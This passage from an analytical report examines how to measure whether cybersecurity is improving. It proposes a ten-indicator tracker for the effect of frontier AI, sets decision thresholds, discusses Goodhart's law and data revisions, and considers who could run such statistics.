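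Most measures of consequence moved the other way, including the incidents in IRIS and the losses reported to the FBI. Healey and Jain found no solid data on deaths. They suggest that pressure on attackers causes weak gangs to fail and the remaining ones to become more dangerous. *Persistent Engagement and the Illusion of Cyber Equilibrium* (Healey and Snyder, 2026) makes a related argument about states, that disrupting an adversary's operations may harm the adversary but is unlikely to bring long-term stability.

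Part of the contrast may arise because the evidence on vulnerability is mostly shares, while much of the evidence on consequence is totals. Suppose the number of applications in use doubles while the share with a common flaw falls from 68% to 48%. The average application is safer, but the number of flawed ones has risen by about 40%, so attackers have more targets. This can't be the whole explanation, because the yearly chance of an incident in IRIS is a rate, and it rose too.

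### The favourable measures a year later

The Columbia project planned an annual report but doesn't seem to have published one by late 2026. The firms that supplied its data have released new figures, which are shown in the table below. The detection figures come from Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), the application figures and the time to fix flaws from Veracode's *2026 State of Software Security* (2026), and the last two rows from Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026).

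| Measure | 2025 edition | 2026 edition | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time to detect an intruder | 11 days | 14 days | Worse |
| Intrusions that organisations discovered themselves | 43% | 52% | Better |
| Applications free of OWASP Top 10 flaws | 52% | 50% | Worse |
| Applications with a high-severity flaw | 56% | 51% | Better |
| Time to fix half of all flaws | 252 days | 243 days | Better |
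| Breaches with a human element, such as a deceived employee | 60% | 62% | Slightly worse |
| Known exploited flaws fully fixed | 38% | 26% | Worse |

Mandiant attributes the slower detection largely to the mix of cases it investigated. Spies and North Koreans who pose as remote IT workers try to stay hidden, and the median time to detection was 122 days for both. If such cases rose from 10% to 20% of investigations, and all of them lasted longer than the overall median, that median would rise from about the 56th percentile of the other cases to about the 63rd, even if detection had not slowed for any kind of case.

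The mix of cases could also exaggerate the long improvement since 2011. If most of Mandiant's early cases were espionage, the fair comparison is between more than 400 days then and 122 now. That is still a large fall, about 70%, but much less than the 97% that the headline figures imply. Detection times also leave out intruders whom nobody has found yet. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) describes intruders who used a stealthy tool called BRICKSTORM to stay for nearly 400 days. Many organisations keep activity logs for only 90 days, so investigators often can't tell how such an intruder got in.

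The small drop in Veracode's pass rate may come from a change in its sample. Cyentia's *2025 State of Software Security* (2025) gives the sample as 1.3 million applications, and it later grew to 1.6 million. If the original applications all stayed in the sample and still passed at 52%, a pass rate of 41% among the 300,000 new ones would lower the overall rate to 50%. Changes in the sample could also have raised the pass rate in earlier years, if the customers who joined then wrote better software than average.

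Whether security appears to be improving also depends heavily on the choice of measure. Veracode's report found that fewer applications had a high-severity flaw in 2026, but flaws that were both severe and likely to be exploited rose from 8.3% to 11.3% of all flaws. The share of applications with a known flaw more than a year old also rose, from 42% to 49%.

The clearest deterioration seems to be the fall in the share of known exploited flaws that organisations fixed, though this may reflect a heavier workload more than slower work. Verizon found that the median organisation had 50% more of these flaws to patch than the year before. An organisation that fixed 38% of 100 flaws one year and 26% of 150 the next would have fixed about the same number, 38 and then 39. But the number left open would have grown from 62 to 111, as it also grew among Qualys's customers.

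None of this measures the effect of the strongest AI models. Verizon's and Mandiant's data end in 2025, before the surge in disclosed flaws. Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not consider 2025 "the year where breaches were the direct result of AI".

### When agreement among sources is evidence

Healey and colleagues know that their data are weak. In their slides, they write that rigour is not possible yet, "or ever", and propose a more modest test of whether trends from different sources point in the same direction. Schneier (2025), in *Measuring the Attack/Defense Balance*, quotes an email in which Healey says that trends matter more than specifics and that the project should start with what companies already report. In the comments, a reader, Clive Robinson, objected that a value means little until people can check it independently and compare it with others.

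Agreement between sources is persuasive only if they make different mistakes. Suppose three sources each have a 30% chance of pointing the wrong way. All three will be wrong 2.7% of the time if their errors are independent, but this could rise to 30% if they share the same bias.

The scorecard's sources overlap, so they are less independent than they appear. Cyentia Institute analysts worked on Veracode's data as well as on IRIS. Almost a hundred organisations contribute to Verizon's report, including other security companies. Most of the firms also get their data from paying customers, who are probably more careful about security than other organisations. Security firms have an interest in showing that the threat is growing and that their own customers are improving, which is the scorecard's overall finding. The finding may still be right, but a trend reported by a vendor deserves more confidence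 when a random-sample survey or an insurer's records show the same trend.

AI creates a deeper problem that more accurate data would not solve. According to Verizon, 31% of breaches began with an exploited flaw and 13% with stolen passwords. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) notes that this is the first time in the 19-year history of Verizon's report that stolen passwords were not the most common way in. The scorecard counts this shift as a success because attackers have moved from an easy method to a hard one. But if AI does most of the work of exploiting a flaw, the hard method may have become easy. The scorecard also treats more zero-days and a shorter time to exploit as encouraging, but AI could produce both by helping attackers.

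Ransomware gangs also multiplied in 2026, and the largest ones' share of victims shrank. This is evidence against one of the propositions, under which lower profits should have left fewer, larger gangs.

### Ten indicators for frontier AI

The tracker below is a new proposal that nobody has tested or adopted. It follows the scorecard in stating expectations in advance. It leaves out measures that AI could move in either direction, such as the number of disclosed flaws. Each remaining measure has a fixed denominator and a single direction that counts as improvement.

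| Indicator | Definition | Denominator | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Defenders' head start | Months between vetted defenders getting a model of a given hacking ability and an open-weight model matching it | None, since it is a duration | Longer |
| 2. Zero-day price | Price of a basket of similar zero-days, after inflation | The same basket each year | Higher |
| 3. Attackers' use of AI | Accounts banned for using AI inside a victim's network | Million active accounts | Lower |
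| 4. Exposure | Days that systems lack the fix for a known exploited flaw | Systems monitored | Lower |
| 5. Early exploitation | Flaws that attackers use within 90 days of publication | Products on a fixed list | Lower |
| 6. Time to detect | Median days from break-in to discovery | Intrusions of the same kind | Shorter |
| 7. Businesses attacked | Businesses that suffered a cyber crime other than phishing in the past year | Businesses in a random sample | Lower |
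| 8. Fraud losses | Money that victims report losing to online fraud, after inflation | Residents | Lower |
| 9. Insured losses | Cost of claims that result from attacks, after inflation | Policies, by size of firm and type of cover | Lower |
| 10. Tail risk | Firms that would have to stop work if the most critical shared supplier failed for a day | All firms | Lower |

The next table gives the best available source for each indicator and that source's likely errors. The delay is how old the events are when the figures are published.

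| Indicator | Source | Delay | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Defenders' head start | AI security institutes and independent testers | Weeks | Looks too long if attackers can misuse closed models |
| 2. Zero-day price | Brokers' price lists | Weeks | Advertised prices may differ from those paid |
| 3. Attackers' use of AI | AI companies | 3 to 15 months | Rises with better detection, misses users of open-weight models |
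| 4. Exposure | Security vendors and internet scans | 1 to 2 months, if monthly | Vendors' customers patch faster than others |
| 5. Early exploitation | KEV lists | At least 3 months | Rises with more sensors, and recent figures are too low |
| 6. Time to detect | Firms that investigate break-ins | 7 to 19 months at Verizon | Omits intruders whom nobody has found |
| 7. Businesses attacked | The British survey, or an equivalent | About 4 to 20 months | Misses attacks that firms did not notice |
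| 8. Fraud losses | The FBI and fraud surveys | About 4 to 16 months | Rises when more victims complain |
| 9. Insured losses | Insurers, through their regulators | A year or more | Insured firms have better protection than others |
| 10. Tail risk | A new survey by regulators | About a year | Firms may not know their suppliers' suppliers |

A model's score on a hacking test is a poor indicator of capability for this purpose because a higher score isn't clearly good or bad, since a better model can help either attackers or defenders. Scores also stop being useful quickly, and Axios quotes a warning from Stanford's 2026 AI Index that tests meant to stay hard for years "are saturated in months". The head start avoids both problems. Testers need only record when downloadable and non-downloadable models first reach a fixed level, and a longer gap is better because it gives defenders more time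 to patch before anyone can download a model of the same ability.

Healey and colleagues suggest tracking zero-day prices with an index like the one for consumer prices. One broker's price for a full set of iPhone flaws that can be exploited without any action by the victim rose from $3 million in 2019 to $5 million in 2024. If AI makes such flaws easier to find, the price should fall, possibly before any harm appears. Government demand also affects the price, so a rise is weaker evidence of better defence than a fall is of cheaper attacks.

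*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) gives the fullest published figures on attackers' use of AI. It covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, each scored from 0 to 100 for risk. The share at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. Most users wanted help with preparation, such as writing malware. Only 54 used a model to move between machines inside a victim's network, and this was the strongest marker of a dangerous user.

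The jump from 33% to 56% could have occurred without any increase in dangerous users. Suppose Anthropic banned 200 low-risk users and 100 more serious ones in the first half. If new filters then stopped 120 of the low-risk users before they did anything worth a ban, 80 would remain, and the 100 serious users would make up 56% of the total. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise. They also chose accounts with enough detail to classify, so the 832 are not a random sample. Dividing the number of serious cases by all active accounts would remove the distortion caused by fewer low-risk bans, but companies would have to publish both numbers.

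The tracker should also show exposure, attacks on businesses and insured losses separately for the smallest firms and for those that patch slowest. Otherwise, improvement among well-protected organisations could hide growing harm to the rest. Spending on defence should appear beside the table, because a rise can be good or bad depending on how much harm the extra spending prevents.

### Deciding in advance what would count

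In *Measuring Policy Effectiveness of Cyber Defensibility and Deterrence*, Healey (2024) argues that policymakers should say, before they act, what shape of curve they expect. Healey's example is the US military's policy of "defending forward", or disrupting foreign hackers before they strike. Its supporters promised strong results but never said whether they expected attacks to drop steeply or only grow more slowly, so it is hard to tell whether the policy worked.

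The tracker could test a forecast by the National Academies, which expect AI to favour attackers in the near term because finding flaws and writing attack code are easier to speed up than coordinating repairs across an organisation. Later, continuous AI-assisted defence could reverse the advantage. If they are right, exposure and early exploitation should rise and then fall. The forecast needs a date for this reversal, because without one no result could contradict it.

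Each indicator also needs a threshold below which a change counts as noise. About 3% of British businesses suffer a cyber crime other than phishing in a year. With the current sample, that rate would have to fall by about 1.3 percentage points, to below 1.7%, before chance became an unlikely explanation. Ten times as many interviews would reduce the threshold to 0.4 points. For series that don't come from a sample, such as fraud losses, analysts could base the threshold on the usual size of past yearly changes.

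Even with such thresholds, ten indicators will produce false signals. If each has a 5% chance of crossing its threshold when nothing has changed, there is a 40% chance that at least one will do so in a given year, and newspapers would report that one. Requiring two of the three outcome measures (businesses attacked, fraud losses and insured losses) to improve together makes an error much less likely. Chance alone would produce that result only about 0.2% of the time, assuming independent errors. However, the rule will also miss some real progress. If each measure had a 30% chance of registering a real improvement, at least two would do so only 22% of the time.

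These are the proposed rules, with the response to each result agreed beforehand:

| Result | Verdict | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure and early exploitation both worsen for two quarters running | Early warning | Pay for patching help at slow organisations, and ask AI companies to extend defenders' head start |
| Two of the three outcomes stay better than the baseline for two years, and neither the third nor tail risk is worse | Harm is falling | Keep the policies in place, and review the most expensive ones |
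| Exposure and early exploitation improve, but two outcomes worsen | Harm is arriving by another route | Look for causes that need no software flaw, such as impersonation |
| Anything else | No verdict | Change nothing on the strength of the tracker |

An early warning needs less evidence than an all-clear because a false warning does less harm. It leads a government to pay for some patching it would have wanted anyway, whereas a false all-clear may lead organisations to relax while attacks increase.

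Healey stresses that trend charts show correlation, not causation, so none of these verdicts would establish AI's net effect. That would still require comparing groups with different access to AI.

### When a measure becomes a target

People who know they will be judged by a number tend to improve the number, whether or not they improve what it measures. Economists call this Goodhart's law. Healey suggests a target of cutting the world's mean time to detect an intruder to less than 24 hours by 2030. Suppose a company has ten intrusions. It finds the eight by noisy criminals after 12 hours and the two by spies after 122 days, so its mean is about 25 days. If it stops looking for spies, its mean falls to 12 hours and it meets the target, although its defences have become worse. The tracker therefore treats crime and espionage separately, and a regulator would also have to check that companies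 were still searching for both.

Numbers can mislead in this way even when nobody is cheating. Veracode noticed that thousands of flaws in some applications appeared to have been fixed in a single day. Developers had scanned the wrong files, and when they next scanned the right ones, the software marked every flaw missing from the new scan as fixed. The largest 0.01% of these events accounted for more than a tenth of all closed flaws, so Veracode excluded such mass closures. False closures would be more common if managers earned bonuses for fixing flaws.

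AI companies would have the most awkward incentive, because a company that searches hard for misuse bans more accounts and looks worse than one that doesn't search. To correct for this, auditors could open test accounts that behave like attackers and record how many the company catches. If it catches half of the test accounts and bans 100 real ones, the number of attackers is probably near 200. If it catches 80% the next year and bans 120, the number has fallen to about 150, even though bans have risen. This would work only if the test accounts closely resembled those of real attackers.

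Once a capability test's hacking tasks are public, developers may train on them, deliberately or not, and the model's score then overstates its ability. Testers should keep some tasks private and replace the rest regularly, running old and new tasks side by side for a while so that scores stay comparable over time.

### Revisions

First estimates of several indicators, such as early exploitation and insured losses, will look better than later estimates. The tracker should therefore keep every published version of each figure and compare first estimates only with other first estimates, which Chainalysis failed to do for ransom payments in 2024.

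Analysts could then calculate how much each indicator is usually revised after publication. If the figure for early exploitation is typically revised up by 15% within a year, a first estimate 10% below the last revised figure is not evidence of progress. A verdict should stay provisional until the figures behind it have gone through one full round of revision. When a definition has to change, the publisher should calculate the indicator under both the old and new definitions for at least a year.

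### Why a single index would mislead

Politicians and journalists would like a single number, but whether a combined index rises or falls can depend on how its components are weighted. Suppose exposure falls by 30%, early exploitation falls by 20%, the share of businesses attacked stays the same and losses rise by 40%. With equal weights, the index falls by 2.5%, a slight improvement. If losses get half the weight and the other three share the rest equally, the same data make the index rise by about 12%, a marked deterioration.

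How a score combines its components matters as much as how it weights them. Guru and colleagues add up three components to score a banned account: the nature of the threat, the model's contribution and the impact. An account that scored 80 out of 100 on the first two and zero on impact would still get a fairly high total. If they had multiplied the components, it would have scored zero. They chose addition because they wanted to notice dangerous users before anyone was hurt, but it would be the wrong choice for a measure of harm already done.

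An index would also mix periods. In December 2026, the latest figures on exploited flaws are a few weeks old, while the FBI's loss figures are from 2025, so an average of the two would not describe any particular moment. The components also overlap, since a single ransomware attack can raise exploitation, the survey result and insured losses. A consumer price index works better because every item has a price in the same currency and the weights come from household budgets. Researchers could build a similar index for cyberattacks only if they could reliably price every part of the harm, and then most of the tracker would be unnecessary.

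### Who could run it

Healey wants Congress to create a Bureau of Cyber Statistics, and thinks the necessary measurements might cost several million dollars. A separate bureau would have an advantage over CISA, which would be partly judging its own work. The bureau could also collect confidential data from competing vendors, insurers and AI companies, and publish only the totals.

Mandatory incident reports under CIRCIA would provide better data once the delayed rule takes effect. The rule defines who has to report, so analysts would know roughly how many organisations each count covers and could calculate an incident rate.

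Testing AI models requires different skills. The National Academies found no widely accepted framework for judging how well AI systems attack or defend, or for tracking how those abilities change. *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks* (Galvin, 2026), which announced the findings, says these abilities are developing faster than people can measure them. The National Academies recommend that government and industry build shared frameworks, standards and testing facilities. Cybersecurity Dive reports a similar concern among experts surveyed by the Institute for Security and Technology, that without its own benchmarks the government is "left to take capability claims on faith ...".

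Private testers have begun to fill the gap. Axios reports that in June 2026 Irregular, a laboratory that works closely with OpenAI and Anthropic, released a test of whether models can take over a remote machine and reach a restricted network. A firm that depends on AI companies for business is not an ideal judge of them, so a public body should at least repeat some of the tests. In the United States this could be NIST, the federal standards agency. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) says the agency's tasks include a consortium to develop new ways of measuring AI and meetings at least twice a year on how to build evaluations.

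Britain could probably start sooner. It already has random-sample surveys of businesses and individuals, a regulator that reviews official statistics, and an AI Security Institute that tests frontier models. It would mainly need a larger business survey, patching data from vendors, and a new survey of shared suppliers. With 2025 as the baseline, Britain could get an early warning within months of the first quarterly figures. It could not conclude that harm was falling until spring 2028 at the earliest, when the second business survey after the baseline is due.
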